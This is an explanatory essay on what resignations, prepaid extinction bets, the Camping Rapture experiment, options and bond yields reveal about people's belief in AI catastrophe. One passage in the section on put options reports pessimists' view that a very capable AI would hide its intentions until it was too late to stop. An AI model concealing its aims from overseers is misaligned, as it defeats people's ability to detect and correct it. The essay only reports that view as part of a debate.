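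It is also hard to say how much the resignation lowered the risk. Anthropic could hire another researcher, so any effect had to come mostly through publicity. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, but Forlini complained that Coxon had proposed no law and named no project to shut down, which left readers alarmed but unsure what to do.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a little earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. Benton shares Coxon's fears but explains more specifically how changing jobs could reduce the danger.

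### Why others keep building AI

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc calls this a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would leave the field to whoever worries least.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic in 2025 after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and says that Anthropic itself might cause this. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may otherwise build it. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, for example by setting a standard for how companies test for danger, though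 he is less sure of this than he would like. His job was to help write the document that describes how the company's AI, Claude, should behave.

Small differences in probability can determine whether a careful AI company should stay open. Suppose that if it closed, there would be a 60% chance of somebody building superintelligence within ten years and a 40% chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall risk would be 24%. If the company stays open, its safety work lowers the second probability to 35%, but the extra competition raises the first. If the first rises to 65%, the overall risk is just under 23%, so staying open helps. If it rises to 70%, the overall risk is 24.5%, and the company should close. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within five percentage points. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore agree entirely about the danger and disagree only about whether working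 at Anthropic adds to it.

Goedecke describes a more ambitious reason for staying. Some researchers think the first superintelligence will be able to stop anyone from building another, so whoever builds it will decide whether humanity survives. Someone who believes this and trusts their employer more than its rivals has reason to work harder as *p* rises. People who work for those rivals can reason the same way, and if they all do, the race becomes faster and more dangerous.

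Yudkowsky accepts part of the argument about replacement, agreeing that if AI researchers gave up their enormous salaries, others would take their places, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". But if so, replacement limits the good that most individual researchers can do by staying, as well as the harm. A safety researcher can answer that their replacement would care less about safety, though someone who mainly makes models more capable can't easily say that.

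### Pay and status

The obvious objection is that well-paid people are using the goal of reducing risk to justify keeping their jobs. A commenter on Carlsmith's post estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Another asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares when part of his job might be to say that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith conceded the conflict of interest but planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly to give money away, but also for security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps raising children. An Anthropic employee said that the value of the shares hardly affected their own decisions, but that having a stable, high-status job, friends at work and inside knowledge probably did bias them. Somebody replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

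Money is a poor explanation of why the warnings began. Benton, whom Hubinger managed at Anthropic, writes that he means his estimate and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before anyone got rich from language models. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But someone who entered the field out of fear may still stay in a particular job for the salary.

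Even someone who stays purely for the money may believe the danger is real. Resigning would barely change an engineer's own chance of survival, so a selfish engineer who put the risk at 50% could rationally take the $550,000. The decision to stay is therefore better evidence of what people care about, and of how much difference they think they can make, than of their *p*.

An agreement that stopped every company at once from building superintelligence would remove the excuse that somebody else will build it. Researchers who give that reason should therefore support such an agreement, even though it might cost them their shares. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban until people know far more about how to build superintelligence safely. But he had not signed a prominent public statement calling for a ban, mainly because he was unsure about the statement's requirement for strong public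 support. Coxon asked researchers who keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" to call for different conditions. Speaking up is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning, and the argument that someone else would replace them is no reason to stay silent.

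## Bets that pay out only if the world survives

An ordinary bet on extinction can't show how likely the bettors think extinction is. A bet seems to be a cleaner test of belief than a person's job or pension, which reflects many wishes unrelated to catastrophe, and economists often challenge people with alarming forecasts to make one. Suppose a pessimist and a sceptic bet $100 on whether humanity will survive to 2030. If it survives, the pessimist pays. If it doesn't, nobody is alive to pay or collect. Since the pessimist can only lose money and the sceptic can only gain it, the pessimist should refuse even if 99.9% sure of extinction, and the sceptic should accept at any credence, so an observer can't infer what either believes from their choice.

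### Paying the believer first

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) describes a simple fix in which the sceptic pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and pays it back, plus more, if the world doesn't end.

Let *X* be the amount the pessimist receives now, *V* the amount the pessimist must repay later if the world survives (in today's prices), and *p* the probability that it does not survive. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that will certainly arrive on the repayment date. It is below 1 because a dollar received now could earn interest in the meantime. The pessimist gains *X* for certain and gives up *V* with probability 1 − *p*, so the two sides of the bet are equal when

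*X* = δ(1 − *p*)*V*, that is, when *p* = 1 − *X*/(δ*V*).

If both people care only about the money, the pessimist should accept the bet at any credence above this *p*, and the sceptic at any credence below it. An accepted bet therefore gives a lower limit on the pessimist's credence and an upper limit on the sceptic's.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Caplan (2017) announced the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. He had sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims ends the world before 1 January 2030.

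Yudkowsky can expect to profit from the bet only if he thinks extinction is more likely than a break-even probability, which depends on the interest rate. Because he repays twice what he received, that probability would be 50% if money earned no interest. At a real interest rate of 2% a year, $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017, and the break-even probability falls to 35%. At 5%, it was worth $106, and the break-even probability is 6%. Caplan later repeated the bet with Greg Colbourn, an AI safety campaigner, paying him $250 in 2026 for $500 in 2030. Interest matters much less in that bet because the wait is less than four years.

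| Bet | Break-even *p* at 0% real interest | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, taken as 4 years | 50% | 46% | 39% |

In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wrote that he mainly saw the first bet as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is zero.

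The bet therefore provides little evidence that Yudkowsky's credence was very high. Assuming 2% interest, someone who put the risk at 40% would have accepted it, as would someone who put it at 99%. Caplan would have had to ask for a larger repayment to tell them apart. Someone with a credence of 90% should have been willing to promise up to about $1,300 in 2030, and someone at 99% up to about $12,900.

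The terms also cover much less than existential catastrophe. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on the final date, even if AI has taken permanent control. Under the terms, he also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI to end the world. A person who was almost certain that AI would eventually kill everyone, but saw only a 20% chance of that by 2030, should have turned the bet down at 2% interest.

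Yudkowsky was also betting for the joke, which he probably valued as much as the $100. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky asked him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

### Who can be trusted to repay

A prepaid bet is a loan that the borrower need not repay if everyone dies, and the lender has to trust the borrower to repay it otherwise. If Caplan had thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay even if the world survived, his break-even probability of extinction at 2% interest would have been 28%, not 35%.

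A pessimist who sets money aside to guarantee repayment loses the benefit of the bet. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to put away about $155 in 2017 at 2% interest, which is $55 more than he received. He would have had less to spend before the end of the world than if he had never made the bet. The bet benefits only a pessimist who spends the money and expects to repay it from later income or by selling something he can use until then, such as a house.

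Doubling money in four years also means a real interest rate of about 19%, so a pessimist who could get an ordinary bank loan would usually do better to take one. Colbourn has said that he could not get one, because a bank had refused him a mortgage on the grounds that his rental income was small and irregular, regardless of his other assets.

Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. A donor who favoured animal charities gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he was still alive at the end of 2027. At the time, he thought the chance of extinction by then was a little under 50%, so on money alone the bet was close to break-even. But he also thought €10,000 would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than twice as much would later, and he wanted to show publicly that he was serious.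 Someone with those motives could reasonably take the bet even if they thought the chance of extinction was well below the break-even probability, so taking such a bet is clearer evidence of commitment to the cause than of a particular probability.

### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

The clearest test of belief with real money involved a religious prophecy. Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on Earth until its destruction on 21 October. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May.

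In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 now and a larger amount four weeks later. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside a public hall in Alameda, California, where Camping led a Bible study. On 14 May they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists share much of Family Radio's theology and think Christ will return soon, but their church rejects attempts to name the date. The researchers paid each participant $5 in cash for taking part and gave $3 to the participant's organisation.

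The researchers showed each participant a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. Participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day, and the smallest amount they circled was their cutoff. If they preferred the $5 to every amount shown, they ticked a box saying so.

Coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count. Some participants needed one head, a 50% chance, and others needed four heads in a row, a chance of about 6%. If the choice counted, a researcher drew a ball marked with an amount. Participants who had circled that amount received a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead, and the rest received a $5 cheque they could cash at once. This method gives people a reason to answer honestly. Because the ball sets the amount, a participant who would accept $20 but claims to need $50 gains nothing, and if the researcher draws a $30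 ball, they get $5 instead of the later $30 they would have preferred.

The formula for a prepaid bet converts the cutoff into a probability, with *X* as $5 and *V* as the cutoff. A person with no impatience who gave the prophecy a 50% chance would want at least $10 in four weeks. At 80% the cutoff would be $25, and at 99% it would be $500.

The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Family Radio meetings. They excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers and two observers who were not members, which left 23 members to compare with 29 Adventists. All but one of the 23 preferred $5 today to any later amount offered, and the exception had a cutoff of $200. The researchers recorded a cutoff of $500 for the other 22, which made the group's median $500 and its mean $487. Among the Adventists, the median was $7 and the mean about $20.

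The Adventists' median provides an estimate of δ. If they wanted $7 in four weeks in place of $5 today because of ordinary impatience and the bother of keeping a cheque, δ is 5/7. For the Family Radio members,

5 = (5/7) × (1 − *p*) × 500,

so 1 − *p* is 0.014 and *p* is 98.6%. This is a lower limit, because most of the members might have turned down much more than $500. The ethics board would not let the researchers offer sums large enough to find out. The result agrees with what the members said about themselves, since the vast majority reported that they were certain.

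The Adventists also put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40% on average, which is consistent with their low cutoffs. If that 40% is spread evenly over 40 years, the chance of Judgment Day in any particular four weeks is about 0.1%, which should add half a cent to the cutoff. For the same reason, the experiment would reveal nothing about most people who worry about AI. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% in ten years would have a cutoff less than a cent higher than someone who saw no danger, and ordinary differences in impatience would hide that difference.

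### Other explanations for the refusals

Twenty-three people is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. If only half of the people at those meetings would have turned down the later money, the probability that at least 22 of the 23 sampled would do so is about 1 in 350,000.

A bigger concern is who agreed to take part. About half of the people who read the consent form declined. Some said the task resembled gambling, or that it was work, which they would not do on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues infer that the strictest believers were less likely to take part, so the full group may have been even more certain. But everyone at the table had chosen to attend Camping's Bible study within two weeks of the predicted date, so the result applies to his committed followers and not to the many people who had only heard him on the radio and wondered whether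 he was right.

Doubt that the researchers would pay could also explain the members' choices, but only if they thought a post-dated cheque had less than a 1.4% chance of being honoured. The Adventists were given the same promise and evidently trusted it. Family Radio members could have been more suspicious of university researchers, but hardly that much more, and they were willing to accept a cheque for the $5.

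A religious motive for refusing is much harder to rule out. In the researchers' own model, only people with complete faith earn salvation. A member who privately gave the prophecy a 60% chance might have felt that asking for money in June would betray God, and would then have made the same choice as a member who was certain. The participants chose in private, so they had little reason to impress one another, but they could still have wanted to prove their faith to God, to themselves, or to the researchers who helped them when the instructions were confusing.

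Proving it also cost members little. Someone willing to take any later amount above $5 could expect $79 on average if the choice counted, $74 more than the immediate payment. A member who refused therefore gave up less than $5 on average when the choice had a 6% chance of counting, and about $37 when it had a 50% chance. If some members had been wavering, the higher cost might have led a few to ask for the later money, though even $37 is a small price for anyone who thinks that heaven may depend on the answer. Members' answers did not differ noticeably between the two conditions, but with around a dozen members in each, the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

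The members' behaviour after the date passed suggests that many did believe. The researchers read 1,538 messages about the prophecy, posted on an online forum in the month before and the month after 21 May. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the essay had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. People who only professed the belief would have had no reason to spend the night correcting the calculation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that most of these 23 people took the prophecy very seriously, but the 98.6% figure depends on the assumption that they cared only about the money.

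### Taking out a large loan

A pessimist can take out a bank loan instead of finding a sceptic to bet with, because the loan works like a prepaid bet. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that AI doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously.

The saving rule shows when he is right. Suppose the person with $100 now, who expects to earn $60 in the second period, can borrow without interest. At a 10% risk of extinction, they should save $16 if γ is 1 or $19 if γ is 3. At a 90% risk, they should borrow $45 if γ is 1, but only $9 if γ is 3, because they might survive and have to live on what is left of the $60 after repaying the loan. Massive borrowing makes sense only for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and do not greatly mind being poor if they are wrong. Most people who worry about AI are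 not, by their own account, nearly certain of catastrophe.

Soares and Yudkowsky point out that no bank would knowingly lend for that purpose, and they refuse to invent a business plan to get the money. This answers the suggestion that they should borrow a fortune without security. It does not apply to a well-paid engineer with a valuable house, who could borrow against it without lying to the bank.

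Even that engineer would gain less than the challenge suggests, because she would have to start repaying the loan right away. Suppose she borrows $300,000 against her house at 6% over 30 years and spends it. Her payments are about $1,800 a month. If everyone dies after ten years, she will have repaid about $216,000, leaving her ahead by $84,000, not $300,000. If nobody dies, she will owe another twenty years of payments on money she has already spent. She might also lose the house if AI takes her job, a danger that worries many of the same people.

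### Shorting the market

In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen proposed that people who expect AI to destroy the world should short some markets or bet on larger price swings. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. Cowen thinks prices would fall as the danger became clearer, so the pessimists could collect their gains before the catastrophe. If they had no use for the money, they could send it to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years.

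An investor who shorts a share can lose far more than the original stake. If the price doubles, the loss equals everything the investor received for the share, and the lender may demand more collateral long before any crash. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon makes this objection and adds that investors who are right about where the price will end up can go bankrupt before it gets there. AI companies might well double in value several times before causing a disaster.

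Cowen's later version avoids this problem. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money" put options and keeping the rest in ordinary investments. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. It is out of the money when that price is below the current one, so it is cheap and usually expires worthless unless prices fall sharply. The buyer can lose only what the put cost. Cowen says that if the catastrophe never comes, the buyer can think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy.

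The journalist Tom Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, but he sees some risk that it will kill everyone. He argued that shorting would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which investors could cash in their puts.

So a put is a bet on visible trouble before extinction, not on extinction itself. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $30 in a crash, and that ordinary crashes make it worth 70 cents on average. It is worth buying if AI adds more than one percentage point a year to the chance of a crash that leaves time to collect. Suppose also that two people both put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%. One thinks half of the paths to extinction begin with such a crash, which adds about 2.8 points a year and makes the put worth $1.55. The other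 thinks only a tenth of them do, which adds about 0.5 points and makes it worth 85 cents. Only the first should buy the put, although both have the same *p*.

Many pessimists take the second view. At a conference in Berkeley, several told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would hide its intentions. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen objects that the pessimists are already worried, and asks why mounting evidence, such as more cyberattacks, would not also persuade the public or investors. He doubts that the pessimists have good grounds for being so confident now if no future evidence can convince anyone else.

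This is a fair challenge to someone who expects years of worsening incidents and still dismisses puts as useless. It has less force against someone who relies on a theoretical argument that many intelligent people have already read and rejected, and who expects no decisive evidence until AI is too powerful to stop. That position is hard to test, but it is not a mistake about finance. Share prices also might not fall even if investors became convinced that AI is dangerous. They could still pay more for shares in AI companies, because each investor could collect the profits in the meantime and none could prevent the disaster by selling. Strange Loop Canon at first doubted the claim that nobody can bet on a sudden end, but eventually accepted it.

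According to Cowen, timing is less of a problem than it seems, because investors can buy short-dated puts and replace them when they expire. But they must pay for each replacement. At $5,000 a year, a decade of protection costs $50,000, and an investor who then stops buying gets nothing from a crash in the eleventh year. Cowen points out that if the money came out of savings and the world ended too suddenly to collect, the buyer would have lost no enjoyment. This is true only of money that the buyer would never have spent. Someone who has responded to the same forecast by saving less and travelling more gives up a dollar of travel for every dollar spent on puts.

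### Betting that AI will succeed

Most investment advice from people worried about AI has gone in the opposite direction. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that they told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which paid off well, and that some recommend options that gain if the whole market rises steeply. They argue that AI will become enormously powerful and may then kill everyone. He thinks the first claim matters more for an investor, and that the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

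Cowen does not accept such purchases as a test. Shares usually earn a normal return for the risk involved even if the buyer's theory is wrong, so owning them takes little conviction. The purchases also don't test the disputed step, because someone who bought Nvidia in 2020 may have expected extinction, abundance or better video games.

A bet on the first step can at least be about an outcome that people will live to see. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Considering only the money, his side should accept the bet if they think their probability of winning is above 20%. If their own incomes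 will also have risen by 15% when they win, an extra dollar will be worth less to them, and with γ = 1 the break-even probability is about 22%.

Because somebody will probably be able to collect, the bet puts a clear limit on the probability a person assigns to explosive growth, but not to extinction. A person could think such growth 80% likely and extinction 1% likely. Another could expect AI to kill everyone while the growth statistics still looked ordinary, and would have no reason to take MacAskill's side of the bet.

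### Reasons to turn down a bet

Cowen suspects that pessimists refuse to buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all". Caplan notes that although Yudkowsky has many followers, nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until Colbourn did in 2026. Both economists treat inaction as evidence of disbelief, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the rejected offer was.

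Suppose someone says that extinction by 2030 is 90% likely but turns down a bet that would give them $250 now and require them to pay back $500 in 2030 if the world survives. At 2% interest, they are giving up an expected gain of about $204. That is surprising if money is their only concern, but a busy person might well give up $204 to avoid a public argument and several years of questions about it. Others object to gambling, as some of the people outside Camping's meeting did. Someone with good credit may have a cheaper loan available.

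Larger stakes make these excuses less convincing but introduce a better one. With $25,000 now against $50,000 in 2030, the expected gain is about $20,400, which few people would refuse just to avoid embarrassment. But by the person's own estimate, there is a 10% chance that they will have to pay the $50,000. Someone with modest savings could sensibly refuse, and a careful sceptic would not offer them the bet.

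A refusal is most informative when the same person has accepted slightly easier terms. If someone accepts $250 now in return for paying $500 in four years, but refuses to promise $1,000, they are probably not refusing out of shyness or a principle against gambling. At 2% interest, their implied probability of extinction is between 46% and 73%, if they could afford the $1,000. Camping's followers were given a long list of such offers on a single page, but most people who state a high probability of AI catastrophe have never received even one on terms they had reason to accept.

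## What long-term interest rates reveal about expected catastrophe

A person who buys a government bond gives up money now for more money later, much like the choice researchers offered Camping's followers. People who expect everyone to die before the bond pays out should refuse to lend unless the interest rate is very high, because the later money would be useless. A low rate therefore suggests that most lenders don't expect this. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They later turned it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), last revised in June 2026.

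Their reasoning builds on the saving rule, by which people save less when a future dollar is worth less to them:

1. People who expect AI to kill everyone, or to make them very rich, therefore save less and borrow more.
2. If many people expect either outcome, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, so the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation) rises.
3. Long-term real interest rates were low.
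4. So investors as a whole did not expect extinction or explosive growth soon.

In the simplest version of the model, the yearly real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + λ + γ*g*,

where ρ, λ and γ stand for impatience, the hazard rate and risk aversion, as before, and *g* is the yearly growth in people's spending. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, no hazard and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues collected had never gone above 5%.

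A hazard of extinction has a similar effect. Suppose the interest rate is 2% when nobody expects extinction, and everyone then comes to believe that the chance of it is 1% a year. Someone who lends a dollar for a year now has only a 99% chance of being able to use the repayment, so the repayment has to rise from $1.02 to $1.02 / 0.99, or about $1.03. This adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. With a hazard of 7% a year, the repayment has to be $1.02 / 0.93, or just under $1.10, which adds 7.7 points. Over ten years, a 1% annual hazard amounts to a risk of about 10%, and a 7% annual hazard to about 50%.

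The effect on a long-term bond's interest rate depends on how long the danger lasts. If everyone expected a 7% yearly risk of catastrophe for ten years and none afterwards, the yearly rate on a 30-year bond would rise by only about 2.5 percentage points, because lenders would spread the compensation for ten dangerous years over thirty.

### Do rates follow growth and mortality?

Earlier researchers studying real interest rates mostly had to guess how much inflation lenders expected. Chow and colleagues avoided this by using bonds whose payments rise with inflation (called TIPS in the US). In the 2023 version of the paper, they compared changes in ten-year real rates with changes in professional forecasters' ten-year growth forecasts, and added data on ordinary bonds to cover more countries. When the growth forecast rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a percentage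 point on average. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi report in a summary that the June 2026 version also finds higher real rates where expected and actual growth are higher.

If interest rates rise by half a point for each point of growth, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the rate, rather than the 28 points that a one-for-one response would add. Investors could hardly overlook either increase. But changes in growth forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the changes in real rates, so other factors usually matter more. There is also no data on how rates respond to 30% growth.

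Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter less to them. If it also brought new things that they badly wanted, such as drugs that stop ageing, a future dollar could stay as valuable as it is now, and people would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept that expected growth might then leave interest rates unchanged. A risk of extinction would still raise them, because new products have no value to people who don't live to use them.

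There is less evidence on mortality. Chow and colleagues cite studies of people whose life expectancy changed, including one from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This supports the first step of the argument, but a change in one group's saving may not change a whole country's interest rate. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of existential risk and real interest rates and found essentially none. Evidence about wars and other disasters can't replace such studies, because people who expect to survive a disaster have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. The claim that fear of extinction raises rates therefore rests mainly on theory.

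### Low rates in 2022, higher rates in 2026

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. A year earlier, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%, so its buyers had agreed to lose purchasing power. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, people who knew better could profit by borrowing at low rates or betting that rates would rise.

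Rates have since risen considerably. The 30-year real rate was 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By late September 2026 it was about 2.95%, close to a level that Kotok (2026) described in *The Scott Bessent Trade* as not seen for 25 years. The 10-year rate had also reached 2.95% by early December, as Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

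If nothing else had changed since 2022, the rise in the 10-year rate would match investors coming to believe in an added risk of catastrophe of about 1.3% a year, or 12% over ten years. That is close to Hubinger's estimate, but there are more ordinary explanations. In June, Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributed part of the year's rise in yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) to a surge in corporate borrowing, much of it to build data centres. One investor it quoted put AI companies' capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. Heavy borrowing can push up interest rates even if no lender expects a catastrophe. Higher expected inflation is a weaker explanation, since Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in the real (inflation-adjusted) rate.

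The natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks faded, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026), Christensen and Rudebusch tried to trace this rise to particular kinds of news by adding up the rate's movements in the three days around each event of a given kind. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings for none of it. Around releases of AI models, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle.

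A real interest rate of nearly 3% is therefore compatible with no fear of extinction, or with a widespread belief in a 10% risk over ten years, which would add only about one percentage point to the rate. A widespread belief in a 50% risk over the same period is much harder to reconcile with that rate, because something else would have to be lowering it by several points.

### Bond yields around 30 AI releases

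Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it is easier to look for the effect of AI in how rates move when news arrives. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, examines bond yields around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on either side. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of these periods overlap, and the paper uses a regression to separate the effects of releases that were close together.

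Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds began falling 10 to 15 days before new models were released, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. A fall of 0.1 points makes a bond that pays everything in 20 years worth about 2% more. Yields may have fallen early because news leaked, since some outside experts had early access to the models.

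Andrews and Farboodi tested in two ways whether this could be chance. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which meant dropping releases after early July 2025. Separately, they sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI had moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). The table gives the probability of seeing such large movements if AI releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

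| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster progress than expected | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress than expected | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, the evidence of an effect is fairly strong for releases that brought forecasts forward, at least in the shorter period. It is weaker for all releases together, and there is no sign of one when progress disappointed. In the shorter period, yields also tended to fall further when the Metaculus date moved closer by more.

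A few events could still distort such a small sample. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out any single date makes little difference to the results, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes the effect statistically insignificant. Even then, yields still fall around releases that brought good news about progress.

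Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, strangely, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases.

The study had reached its main finding a year earlier. Its first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), appeared in July, and the version that Andrews and Farboodi published with the National Bureau of Economic Research that year covered releases in 2023 and 2024. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reported that they were "very, very surprised" by the result, since faster growth should raise yields. The earlier version relied on a simple model in which one representative person stands for all investors. The new version adds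 the 2025 releases and leaves the interpretation more open, also considering explanations that other economists proposed in response.

### Less growth, less danger or more caution

In the simple model, yields fall when investors expect less growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. With γ at 2, the average fall in yields around a release is equivalent to a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money, since a bond is worthless in both cases. We therefore can't tell from a fall in yields whether investors became less afraid of extinction or less hopeful of abundance.

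Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these changes are surprisingly large. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would fall by a total of 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising that probability, investors must have started with one of at least 2.9%. But the entire 10-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. It is also hard to see why evidence of faster progress would reassure people who feared extinction by AI.

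Another test compares ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. Around AI releases, ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. The change is only marginally significant for many of these bonds, but it suggests that something besides the chance of an extreme outcome was moving yields, perhaps lower expected inflation.

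Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. In the model, a variance of *v* in yearly growth lowers the rate by ½γ²*v*. If γ is 2, and people who used to expect growth to vary by about 2 percentage points from its average now expect it to vary by 10, the rate falls by 1.9 points. That is more than enough to offset the effect of a 1% hazard of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that uncertainty played very little part in the falls around AI releases, but it could still help explain why the overall level of rates is not higher.

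### Demand for safe assets

Yields could fall without anyone changing their mind about growth or extinction in the way the simple model suggests. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, people who depend on their wages may want to hold more safe bonds. Maresca has since built a model of this kind, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises. In it, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Yields could also fall if most of the gains from AI went to wealthy people, who tend to save a larger share of their money and might put some of it into bonds.

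Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news about AI makes the US government's debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises roughly in step, but much government spending does not. Official estimates imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the fundamental value of the government's debt. If investors fully allowed for this, yields on ordinary government bonds would fall by about 0.7 points. The calculation already includes the usual tendency of faster growth to raise real interest rates.

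If this account is right, falling yields reflect optimism about growth. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that insurance against a US government default should then also have become cheaper, and they found no clear pattern in its price. This test is not decisive, because they looked only at five-year insurance and investors may worry more about inflation reducing the debt's real value than about outright default.

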